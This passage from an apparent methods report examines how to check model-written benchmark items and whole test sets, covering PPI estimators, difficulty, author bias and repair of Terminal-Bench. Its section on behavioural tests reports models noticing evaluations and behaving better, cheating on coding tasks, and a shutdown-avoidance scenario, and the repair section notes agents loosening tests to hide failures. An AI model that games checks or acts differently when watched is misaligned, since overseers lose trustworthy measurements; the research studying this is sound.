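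A refined version, PPI++, counts only part of the model's contribution. It multiplies the model's labels by a weight chosen to make the variance as small as possible, here about 0.65. These are the results of four methods on the same data:

| Method | Estimated defect rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 9.5% | ± 4.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 10.8% | ± 4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.5% | ± 3.3 points |
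| PPI++ | 10.1% | ± 2.9 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse than using no model at all. Prediction-powered inference gives the precision of about 300 human labels used alone, and PPI++ gives that of nearly 390. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also prove that for yes/no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as the most efficient estimator possible.

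Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction for a different reason. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled items resemble the rest. If they come from a set with a different defect rate, the estimate is biased, even if the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid in that case. A team that can label a random sample of its own items should therefore use prediction-powered inference. A team that has only older labelled items or planted defects needs the Rogan-Gladen correction, and has to assume that the reviewer's error rates are the same on its own items. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method that builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output.

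These methods also need a reasonable number of human labels. If the model and the human annotators agree on all of the first 60 items, the estimated variance of the difference between their labels is zero, and the formula gives almost no uncertainty. By the rule of three, they could still disagree on up to 5% of the set. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because its methods became unstable with fewer, although it estimated regression coefficients, which are harder to estimate than a single rate.

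### How many labels a model can save

Adding model labels can reduce the need for human ones only up to a limit. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study models that grade other models' answers. They prove that model labels can cut the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human and model labels. In the example above, ρ² is about 0.50, so model labels could cut the number of human labels by a factor of at most 1.98, and PPI++ came close to that.

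Their best-known result is that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels. It holds under these conditions:

- The true score and the judge's score are both yes or no.
- People label a random sample, and the method gives an unbiased estimate without using anything else about the items.
- The judge's score matches the true one at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly.

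Under the last condition, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the saving can't exceed a factor of two. In experiments on MMLU, the limit on the saving stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. Dorner and colleagues show that the judge's labels can be useless at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%.

The proof also applies to checking items because it treats both scores only as yes/no variables. "The answer is correct" becomes "the item is sound", and the evaluated model's score becomes the share of sound items. The last condition, which originally compared the abilities of two models, now requires the reviewer to be right no more often than a reviewer that approves every item.

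When defects are rare, many reviewers are no more accurate than approving every item would be. This was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Balepur and colleagues' test of question-writing rules, so its labels could at most have halved the human work. The reviewer in the worked example is right 94.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for approving everything, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to it, but the limit from its correlation with human labels does.

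The largest possible saving depends heavily on the defect rate. The next table applies the general limit to two reviewers. The first has the sensitivity and false-flag rate that Aggarwal and Hu measured for overspecified tests, and the second is a weaker, hypothetical one.

| Defect rate | Sensitivity 89%, false-flag rate 4% | Sensitivity 60%, false-flag rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.24 | 1.33 |
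| 5% | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| 2% | 1.34 | 1.05 |

A good reviewer can cut the human work to less than a third when 20% of the items are defective, but only to about three quarters when 2% are. A weaker reviewer saves little at either rate.

Dorner and colleagues describe some exceptions to the limit. A judge can save more checking if it makes far fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates, or if its task is much easier. The proof also doesn't cover checking flagged and unflagged items at different rates, as in the example with 190 checks, because the sample is no longer uniform. But in their experiments with strong models, adding a judge to a stratified sample rarely improved on stratified sampling alone by more than a factor of two.

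The limit applies only to estimating the defect rate. A model reviewer can save much more expert reading when the goal is to find defects to repair. In the earlier example, an expert found 60 defects by reading 100 flagged items. The expert would have had to read about 750 random items from the same set to find as many.

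## Sound items that together make a poor test

A set of items can be a poor test even if every question is clear and has a correct answer key. The questions may be too easy to separate good models from better ones, cover only part of an ability, favour some models, or measure the wrong construct. These are faults of the set as a whole, so they cannot be found by checking items one at a time.

### The argument for checking only the items

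A team that checks nothing but its items could defend this as follows:

1. The checks ensure that every mark is right.
2. A score is the average of the marks, so it is the model's true success rate on these items.
3. The success rate on these items reflects the ability that the test is about.
4. The scores therefore show which models have more of that ability.

The methods in the earlier sections can make nearly every mark correct, and the success rate is simple to calculate from the marks. The weakest step is inferring an agent's ability from its success rate on these items. Suppose a model writes 1,000 refund tasks, and the customer is entitled to the money in all of them. Every task passes replay, model review and an expert's reading. An agent that grants every request scores 100%, but if the shop should refuse 30% of real requests, the agent would handle only 70% of real requests correctly.

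The inference works only if the items cover the ability, are fair to all models and test the intended construct. The items must also be hard enough to show which models are better.

### Coverage

A common safeguard is to remove items that are too similar. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that embeds each item and discards it if its embedding is too close to another item's. This removes near-duplicates but cannot reveal a missing topic. The 1,000 refund tasks could involve different products, customers and wording, and so easily pass such a filter.

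It is safer to list what the test should cover before anyone writes an item. For BenchBench, the set of model-written questions whose human audit was described earlier, Zheng and colleagues first summarised existing tests as "domain cards", which list topics, typical terms and constraints such as language. Each model that wrote questions then had quotas for topics, question formats and difficulty, and a program requested more questions where a quota was unmet. However, the cards inherit any gaps in the tests they summarise.

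Without such a plan, coverage depends on the model that writes the items. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used *Bloom*, Anthropic's tool for generating tests of behaviour, to have several models write political questions that test for bias. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did, while GPT-5's questions were largely neutral. Each question could be a fair item, but the sets would test reactions to different political content.

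Variations on one idea also make a set look larger than it is. At one of Bloom's settings, 50 test conversations come from ten scenarios and four variations of each. The formula for the effective number of reviewers applies here too. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 conversations count as about 17 independent ones.

### Difficulty

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested whether model-written questions are as demanding as human-written ones. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. One, CondaQA, is about negation. For example, a passage might say that a fire destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. The other, DROP, requires counting, comparing or calculating with quantities in a passage.

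Getting valid questions took several rounds of work. With early prompts, only 37.5% of the CondaQA questions and 25% of the DROP questions followed the original annotation guidelines. The researchers then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first to pass a series of model-run filters. In final samples of 114 and 100 questions, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen language-technology researchers compared old and new questions side by side and preferred the new ones slightly more often.

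To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues used only new questions that a researcher had judged valid and on which at least two of three annotators gave the same answer. Five models took both versions. The scores are accuracy for CondaQA and word overlap with the correct answer for DROP, both in percent:

| Model | CondaQA, by people | CondaQA, by GPT-4 Turbo | DROP, by people | DROP, by GPT-4 Turbo |
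|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Average | 74.1 | 80.9 | 60.7 | 81.6 |

Every model scored higher on the model-written questions than on the human-written ones, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. GPT-4 Turbo gained no more than the others, so the questions were not easier only for the model that wrote them. Gill and colleagues suggest that people write more varied and creative questions, and note that the human CondaQA questions were much longer. The filters they used may also have made the model-written questions simpler.

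Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the gap. DROP's writers had to find questions that an older reading model got wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo did not have to. Annotators also screened only the new questions for ambiguity, so the old ones may be harder partly because of defects. In the side-by-side comparison, the researchers judged only 58% of the human CondaQA questions valid, compared with 65% of the new ones. In other work, though, models also scored an average of 5.7% higher on Sordo and colleagues' generated sets than on existing tests in the same languages.

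Easy items make small differences between models hard to detect. Suppose two models get 60% and 70% of hard items right, and both get 99% of easy ones right. On a test where nine items in ten are easy, they score 95.1% and 96.1%. For the gap to exceed its 95% margin of error, the test would need about 170 items if all were hard, but about 3,200 with this mixture.

Asking for harder questions helps only partly, because models make more mistakes when they write them. BenchBench required each question to have a difficulty label. Automatic checks and a model judge removed 4% of the questions at the easiest level and 20% at the hardest. They also removed 8% of ordinary questions and 19% of those meant to trip models up. These removals are not confirmed defects, but they suggest a team that asks for hard items should expect to check more of them.

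### Choosing a model to write the test

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the models that answer questions best also write the best tests. Six models wrote questions for nine sets, which differ in subject, language and use of images, and ten models answered them. A program compared answers with the key where it could, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the remaining 22%. The table shows the share of each model's questions that the checks removed and the discrimination of the rest, measured here by the item-total correlation.

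| Author | Removed | Average discrimination | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 81% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next | 14.1% | 0.189 | 81% |

Authors that had more questions removed tended to produce question sets with lower discrimination, with a correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many sets look hard because their questions are invalid or ambiguous. This is plausible because a wrong key or vague wording makes marks noisy, but a correlation across six authors is weak evidence. Its 95% range runs from about −0.95 to 0.39, and the correlation shrinks to −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

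The link between answering well and writing good tests was also weak, with a rank correlation of about 0.37. If this too rests on six models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least that well about a quarter of the time. BenchBench therefore can't settle whether strong models write better tests, but it does show that a model's overall results as a test writer are a poor guide to its results in a particular subject. Qwen3-Next's questions had the lowest discrimination overall, but its computer science questions in Chinese had the highest, at 0.434.

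### Tests that favour their author

Removing defective items can give an advantage to the model that wrote them. Suppose two models each know the answer to 85% of questions, and their mistakes are independent. One of them writes 1,000 questions with answer keys, and an expert removes the 150 whose keys are wrong. The remaining 850 items are all valid, but they are also all questions that the first model answered correctly when it wrote the keys. If it gives the same answers when tested, it scores 100%, while the other model scores 85%.

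Real models are less consistent than this. On BenchBench's English computer science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79% on its own questions, 9 points lower than on questions from other companies' models. Qwen models scored 3 points lower on questions from their own family. The other six families scored higher on their own questions, by less than 3 points. These gaps reflect both favouritism and question difficulty, because a model that writes hard questions will score badly on them too. The whole panel scored about 3 points lower on Claude's fixed-answer questions than on other models', which explains only part of Claude's 9-point gap.

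*Silencer* (2025) found a more consistent advantage. Models generally did better on tests they had written themselves, with an average self-bias of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes this bias from a judge's bias toward its own output, and warns that the two may compound when the same model writes the test and grades the answers. A team can limit the problem by having models from several companies write the items and checking whether the ranking changes when it leaves out each model's items in turn.

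### Why matching an old ranking proves little

Developers of automatic tests often show that their test ranks models in the same order as a respected one. *YourBench* (2025), which generates questions from documents, replicated seven MMLU subjects and ranked eight models by average score in exactly the same order as the original. Eight models can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so the match is very unlikely to be due to chance.

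But almost any test of general ability could produce that order if the models differ enough. Models that are better at history are usually better at mathematics too, so a history test could reproduce a mathematics ranking. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard requirements: scores should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that construct from others (discriminant validity). A matching ranking is evidence only of convergent validity.

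The replica matched the original less well on individual subjects than on the averages. Across the 56 combinations of subject and model, scores on YourBench's replica had a correlation of only 0.38 with scores on the original. The correlation may be low partly because some subjects became easier or harder in the replica. Still, a team could not safely use the replica to learn which subjects a model is weak in. The models in second to fourth place were also only about half a point apart, so another sample of questions could have changed their order.

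Gill and colleagues' results show that a method that preserves model rankings on one dataset may not do so on another. Their new DROP questions kept all five models in the original order, although scores rose by 21 points. On CondaQA, with the same author and the same models, GPT-4o moved from last place to first, though the scores were close together, so some of this may be chance. Other results are also mixed. *SHELF* (2026) cites work by Majurski and Matuszek in which tests based on real documents reproduced human rankings, while in BenchBench the agreement with reference rankings varied sharply from set to set.

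The original test's ranking can also be wrong. If that test rewards memorised answers, a replica that avoids this problem should rank models differently, so a perfect match would suggest that the replica rewards them too.

### Checking a whole set without labels

A team can test a set of items against predictions about its scores. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, built coding tests for five groups of developers at Meta this way. The tasks are real changes to the company's code. An agent sees the title and summary of a change and writes its own version, and GPT-5.5 compares the result with the original. Another agent selects the tasks, runs models on them and revises the selection until the scores meet conditions that the researchers call anchors:

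- Clearly stronger models pass more tasks than weaker ones, here by at least 5 percentage points.
- Every model's pass rate is between 10% and 85%, so that there is room to see differences.
- Repeated runs give similar results. The five tests did not use this condition because the researchers ran each round only once.

No one has to label a task, though people choose the expected order of the models and approve each finished test. In one group, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of tasks and the weaker Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. After the agent switched to larger code changes, the pass rates were 67% and 59%.

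This method risks being circular, because an agent that keeps revising a test until the expected model wins may end up with tasks that happen to suit that model. To address this, the agent changes which tasks it selects before it changes the pass mark, and it may not change the grader to get the result it wants. The researchers also simulated models with no true differences by shuffling results within each task. Random selections of tasks met the conditions in at most 1.4% of simulations, even with five attempts. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out the effect of deliberate revisions.

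Better evidence comes from models that played no part in building the tests. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of newly drawn tasks, and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low. Both differences are in the expected direction and larger than chance would explain. GPT-5.5 was also the grader and may have scored its own work too highly, but this can't explain the difference between Opus 4.7's two settings.

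The researchers also tried the conditions on a set of trivial tasks and five graders that they had broken on purpose:

| What was wrong | Strongest model passed | Weakest model passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the real grader) | 73% | 64% |
| Tasks were tiny changes to one file | 95% | 91% |
| Grader compared patches with the wrong originals | 0% | 0% |
| Grader read only the agent's own account of its work | 96% | 90% |
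| Grader did not see the original change | 100% | 90% |
| Grader judged only length | 65% | 54% |
| Pass mark was 10 out of 100 | 100% | 98% |

All six broken graders failed, but on this sample of 52 tasks the real grader also failed the usual conditions, because some models were less than 5 points apart. The researchers therefore used a looser rule, fixed before they rescored the patches, which the real grader passed and the broken ones failed. The most worrying broken grader read only the agent's account, not the code. It still ranked the models correctly and failed only because its pass rates were too high, and it would have been accepted with a pass mark of 94.

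Three engineers then reviewed 30 random tasks, one engineer per task. They rated 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. Four of the poor tasks were unclear or underspecified, and two specified too much. Of 58 verdicts by the grader, the engineers called 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader rejected work for lacking details, such as particular values, that the task had never mentioned. This is the same fault as in an overspecified test. It lowers every model's score, so the models' ranking and the range of scores can still look right. With 6 poor tasks in 30, as in the earlier example of 6 defects in 30 items, the true share of poor tasks could be from about 10% to 37%.

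### Behavioural items without a key

For many tests of behaviour, nobody knows which models should score higher. A stronger model may flatter users less, or it may flatter them more because it is better at working out what they want to hear. These tests also have no answer key to check. Their validity depends on whether the situation would bring out the behaviour in real use and whether the scorer recognises it.

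Model-written tests of behaviour became common after 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They generated 154 sets of questions, many of which test whether a model agrees with a statement, such as one expressing a wish for more power. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, which record the answer that would show the behaviour. But even if the labels are correct, a model that says it wants power may not act to get it, so sound questions about what a model says can still make a poor test of what it does.

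Newer tools test the model in simulated situations instead. With Bloom, a researcher describes a behaviour, and one model writes scenarios that might provoke it. Another model simulates the user and any software tools, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for how common a behaviour is, so they created models with a known behaviour, much as one might plant known defects, by giving ordinary models secret instructions to act in a peculiar way. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The results show that Bloom detects a strong version of a behaviour, but not that it measures weaker, natural ones accurately.

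The researchers also labelled 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their labels, the highest of 11 judges. The researchers had refined the judge's prompt partly in response to Opus 4.1's earlier mistakes, so the figure may be lower for other judges and behaviours. Scores also depend on which model plays the user, so a low score can mean that the test was weak. For one behaviour, an excessively cheerful tone that increases over time, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points with most models in that role, but by only 1 with GPT-5.

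Petri, which explores many behaviours at once, has similar limits. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) runs each model through 181 scenarios with two models as auditors and three as judges. It cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary choice of how many scenarios could provoke each behaviour.

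Models may also notice a test and behave better than usual. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back for revision. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%, counting only cases where the model said so. But some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the conversations, the researchers thought this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become so subtle that some models missed them. If so, the drop in drastic actions would reflect a fault in the test rather than better behaviour.

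*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism without relying on what the tested model says. A judge saw a Petri conversation and a real one and was asked which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the Petri conversation half the time. In scenarios that tempted models to cheat on coding tasks, the judge chose the standard Petri conversation as the real one only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised this to 32.8%. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar approach, a tool based on Petri that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

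Some scenarios remain implausible even when the details are good. In one where a model could prevent its own shutdown, using real resources alone left the figure near zero, and also rewriting the scenario raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also treated real conversations about harmful topics as suspicious, so a low figure doesn't always mean the simulation is poor.

Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the coding scenarios became more realistic, which is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic tests. But the judge still identified the more realistic version as the test about two thirds of the time, so the model may also have been able to recognize it as a test.

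## Combining the checks on a fixed budget

A team with 2,000 new items can't pay experts to read them all, and no cheap check finds every kind of defect. The team has to decide which checks to combine, which items its experts should see, and when the set is clean enough to use.

### Which check finds which defect

In this table, "running" includes both replay and checks using solutions known to be right or wrong. "Yes" means a check finds most, but not all, defects of that kind.

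| Defect | Running | Model reviewer | Response patterns | Expert reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key, writer's slip | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong key, misconception that models share | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Ambiguous question | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Overspecified test | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Scorer rejects a valid format | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
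| Weak test | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Broken environment | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Environment that breaks after release | Yes, if repeated | No | Sometimes | No |
| Wrong construct | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Running an item and having a model read it complement each other best when the defect is in the tests. Running near-miss solutions exposes weak tests, and a model reviewer can spot the overspecified tests that replay misses.

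A response panel can catch slips in the answer key that a reviewer misses, because the panel answers the items without seeing the key. When models share the misconception behind a wrong key, all the model-based checks fail, and someone who knows the subject has to read the item.

### What two checks leave behind

Suppose a model generates 2,000 items, of which 240 (12%) are defective. Running the items removes half of the defective ones, leaving 120 among 1,880 items. A model reviewer that normally catches 60% of defects then reads the rest. If whether the reviewer misses a defect is independent of whether running the item missed it, the reviewer removes another 72 and leaves 48, or 2.7% of the remaining items. If the two checks tend to miss the same defects, the reviewer might catch only 30% of the 120, which would leave 84, or 4.6%. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation ignores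 good items flagged by mistake.

A random audit of 150 items would find about 4 defects if the misses were independent and about 7 if they overlapped. These counts are too close to tell the two cases apart. For example, the audit would find exactly 5 defects 16% of the time if the misses were independent and 13% of the time if they overlapped. At two hours an item, even this audit takes 300 hours, whereas the model review costs about $130 at 7 cents an item.

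An easier way to test for overlap is to plant, say, 50 defects that pass the execution check and count how many the reviewer flags. About 30 flags would suggest that the two checks miss defects independently, and about 15 would suggest that their misses overlap. However, planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones.

False flags matter most when they fall on hard items. Suppose 400 of the 1,760 sound items are hard, and the reviewer wrongly flags 25% of those but only 2% of the others. Discarding every flagged item removes 100 hard items and 27 easier ones. The defect rate barely changes (2.9% instead of 2.7%), but the test loses a quarter of its hard items. If two models get 60% and 70% of hard items right and 99% of the rest, the gap between their scores on the sound items shrinks from 2.3 to 1.8 points. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 30% more items.

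Reviewers seem to be harsher on difficult items. Yuan and colleagues had the model Qwen-Plus rate the soundness of questions from MATH, a set of competition problems they assumed to be free of defects, and it gave harder questions lower ratings. The link disappeared once they controlled for the length of the model's analyses, which suggests that longer analyses contained more mistakes. A flag on a hard item is therefore a reason to show it to an expert rather than discard it.

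### The order of checks and the use of experts

If two checks each reject some items, the cheaper order depends on the cost per rejection. Suppose check 1 costs c₁ per item and rejects a share f₁, and check 2 costs c₂ and rejects f₂. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − f₁)c₂ per item, and the reverse order costs c₂ + (1 − f₂)c₁. Check 1 should therefore go first if

c₁/f₁ < c₂/f₂

If checks are ordered by cost per rejection, a 7-cent review that rejects 4% of items comes before a 50-cent replay that rejects 6%, because the review costs under $2 per rejection and the replay about $8. This assumes that each check rejects the same share of items in either position. But a reviewer finds more when it can see test results, and a panel's responses are useless if the environment is broken, so it often makes sense to run the items first. Expert reading is by far the most expensive check and belongs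 near the end.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, used a similar sequence to pick a small set of hard agent tasks from 54 existing benchmarks:

| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 6,627 |
| Three leading models succeed in at most a third of 18 attempts | 1,311 |
| Gemini 3 Flash judges the task well specified and hard for a good reason | 307 |
| One senior or two junior experts agree | More than 110 |
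| Three senior experts select for difficulty, variety and insight | 100 |
| Experts study agents' attempts, then repair or drop tasks | 82 |

The automated stages cut the experts' reading to less than 5% of the tasks. But selecting for low pass rates also selects for defects, because impossible tasks have low pass rates too. The experts rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. On four tasks from one benchmark, the scorer waited for simulated events that never happened, so every agent ran out of time.

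Automated filters also miss enough defects that teams still need to check some items at random. In the human check of 34 random tasks described earlier, from an early version of this collection, at least 12 were defective. The filters' output doesn't show the defects they miss, so a team can't learn from it how many remain.

People can read every item in a small set. For *SentinelBench*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write 100 tasks in which another agent must watch a simulated website and react to events. Programs first checked the tasks, for example by confirming that an agent would fail if it stopped too early, and the pipeline regenerated any task that failed a check. The researchers then read every instruction, attempted most of the tasks themselves and looked through the logs of repeated agent runs.

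One task asked for an alert if any message mentioned a failure of the payment system. Some background messages described problems on the checkout page, which could reasonably count as payment failures, so the researchers replaced them. They stopped searching when new runs revealed few or no new faults. This is a practical stopping rule, but it doesn't measure the remaining faults, since the same agents may keep missing the same ones.

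When experts can review only a few items, the most useful ones to show them are those on which the checks disagree, such as a task that passes replay but that a reviewer calls overspecified. Items that no strong model gets right are also worth reviewing. To compare two particular models, experts should concentrate on items where the models received different marks, because an item on which both get the same mark adds nothing to the difference between their scores. The experts should judge these items without knowing which model got them right.

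Using fewer reviewers on each flagged item also helps, because it leaves more reviews for unflagged items. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, and "not broken" was never the most common verdict. Assigning two engineers to each flagged task would have left 858 of the 1,430 reviews for the 445 unflagged tasks, or nearly two each. The audit could then have estimated the defect rate of the whole benchmark, though with less certainty about each flagged task.

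### How clean is clean enough

The tolerable defect rate depends on the difference in scores that the test has to detect. Let g be the true gap between two models on sound items, and let B be the largest plausible difference between the rates at which they match bad keys. By the formula in the first section, if the defects favour the weaker model, the observed gap is (1 − e)g − eB. The better model still ranks first as long as the defect rate e stays below

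g/(g + B)

| True gap | B = 10 points | B = 20 points | B = 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9.1% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 2 points | 16.7% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 5 points | 33.3% | 20.0% | 11.1% |

Keeping at least half of the true gap visible requires half these rates. The example pipeline's two possible outcomes, 2.7% and 4.6%, are both low enough to separate models two points apart, even when B is 40, a difference as large as Land and Bikel found for one model in their panel. At that value of B, both rates are too high to separate models one point apart.

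A clean test can still be too small. In their paper on BenchMaker, the item-writing pipeline described in the first section, Yuan and colleagues derive a formula for how confident a team can be in a ranking. If models A and B have observed scores a and b on N items, then

z = (a − b)√N / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

If we had no prior reason to favour either model, the probability that A is really better is Φ(z), the share of a normal distribution below z. The paper prints 1 − Φ(z) instead, which is the p-value of the test. With scores of 91% and 89% on 1,800 items, z is 2.0 and the probability is about 98%.

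The defect rate K doesn't appear in the formula because correcting the scores for it divides both the gap and its standard error by 1 − K, which cancels out. Defects still matter because they shrink the observed gap. If 10% of items are defective, a true gap of 2 points appears as 1.8, and the test needs roughly a quarter more items to reach the same confidence.

The cancellation also depends on both models matching bad keys equally often. A cautious team can drop this assumption by subtracting K × B from the observed gap before calculating z. With B at 20 points, the 98% falls to 93% at a defect rate of 2.7%, and to 86% at 4.6%. So the final claim can depend on whether the reviewer's misses overlap with execution's, even though an audit of 150 items can't determine whether they do.

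### KLEAR

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) combined model and human checks to build a Korean test that separates knowing a rule from applying it. For each of a set of existing exam questions, GPT-5.5 listed the facts and rules the question depends on, which the researchers call an anchor bundle. It then wrote harder questions that rely on the same bundle.

One source question describes charcoal hanging above fire debris in a closed container and asks what this method of recovering traces of fuel is called. A new version mentions only "small black carbonaceous granules", so the test-taker must infer that the method is adsorption. A harder version adds details that also fit other methods.

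Another run of GPT-5.5 checked each candidate against eleven criteria, without access to the writer's reasoning. The criteria included whether the key is correct, whether exactly one option is right, whether the question needs any knowledge outside the bundle, and whether a shortcut gives the answer away. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, also had to get the question wrong for the candidate to pass. Candidates that failed got one revision.

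People then judged the remaining items on five criteria in two stages. They first saw only the question, the options and the key, and judged whether the wording was clear, the situation natural, and the answer free of giveaways such as length or grammar. After recording these judgements, they saw the anchor bundle and judged whether the bundle and the question were enough to support the key, and whether the question required the intended kind of reasoning. This order matters because someone who has just read the relevant rule may not notice that the question is unclear without it.

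| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,964 |
| Passed the automated stage at once | 294 |
| Passed it after revision | 329 |
| Checked by people | 301 |
| Passed the human check at once | 252 |
| Passed it after revision | 35 |
| Final set | 287 |

The annotators found a defect in 49 of the 301 questions (16.3%), although they had all met all eleven model-checked criteria. Many of the defects were mild, and unclear wording was the most common. One question about road signs mentioned that a province's name was out of date, which let a reader rule out two options without knowing the law.

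Revision helped, but it also caused new problems. Of the 14 questions the researchers finally discarded, 8 failed a criterion they had met before revision. Preventing defects worked better. When the writer had the bundle, 1.9% of the candidates needed outside knowledge, compared with 20.4% when it did not.

Writing, checking and revising the candidate questions used 34.4 million input tokens and 65.0 million output tokens from GPT-5.5, or about 350,000 tokens per final question. Human time was the tighter limit, so the annotators checked only 301 of the 623 questions that had passed the automated stage.

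The pipeline is weakest at catching false statements in the bundle. A model wrote the bundle, and the annotators, who were not subject experts, judged only whether it supported the key. A false rule could therefore pass every check. Keeping only questions that GPT-5-nano gets wrong adds to the risk, because questions with wrong keys are more likely to be kept. GPT-6.1 Sol, without the bundle, chose the keyed answer on 92% of the final questions, which is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from the same company as the model that wrote the questions and may make the same mistakes.

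### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Buchanan and colleagues applied a similar division of labour to a test already in use. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had gone through human review, model audits and a search for exploits before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports.

The repair process uses three AI agents. One collects the task files, records of earlier attempts and users' reports. The second looks for a defect, cites its location and drafts a repair. The third reruns the reference solution, challenges the diagnosis and checks that the repair fixes the cause. Some proposed repairs only hid the symptom, for example by loosening a text pattern until the failing answer passed. The agents get at most five rounds of repair per run and can't change the benchmark themselves. The maintainers review each proposal, and the repairs they accepted became version 2.1.

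In 16 of the 28 repaired tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the task, such as a software package or website, had changed since the release. In 8, the problem was in the environment, often a time or memory limit that was too tight. Some tasks had more than one problem. The audit was the first to identify 14 of the 28, and most of the others had already been flagged by users or in an earlier audit by the company Z.ai.

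The process had a precision of 57.1% and a sensitivity of 71.4% when measured against the final list of repairs. These figures imply that it flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missed 8 others that also needed it. Maintainers therefore had to reject 15 flags. The paper doesn't report how much money or time the process took.

Five tasks with mismatched tests accounted for most of the change in pass rates. On one of them, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Some repairs made tasks harder. In one task, a broken build had left the tests with nothing to compare answers against, so wrong answers passed. After the repair, its pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

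When an instruction and a test don't match, a team can change either. Z.ai added the test's hidden requirement to the instruction, while Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. Changing the test is usually better because stating the requirement can reveal part of the solution.

### Checking once or repairing continually

Stronger models expose defects that weaker ones never reach. Of the 28 repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, 19 were rated hard, and the two weakest agents gained nothing from the repairs. If no model can yet solve a task, a wrong test has no visible effect until a model produces a correct solution and the test rejects it. Better models are also better auditors, so a later audit can find faults that an earlier one missed. Tasks that depend on outside software or websites need repeated checks, however good the first one was.

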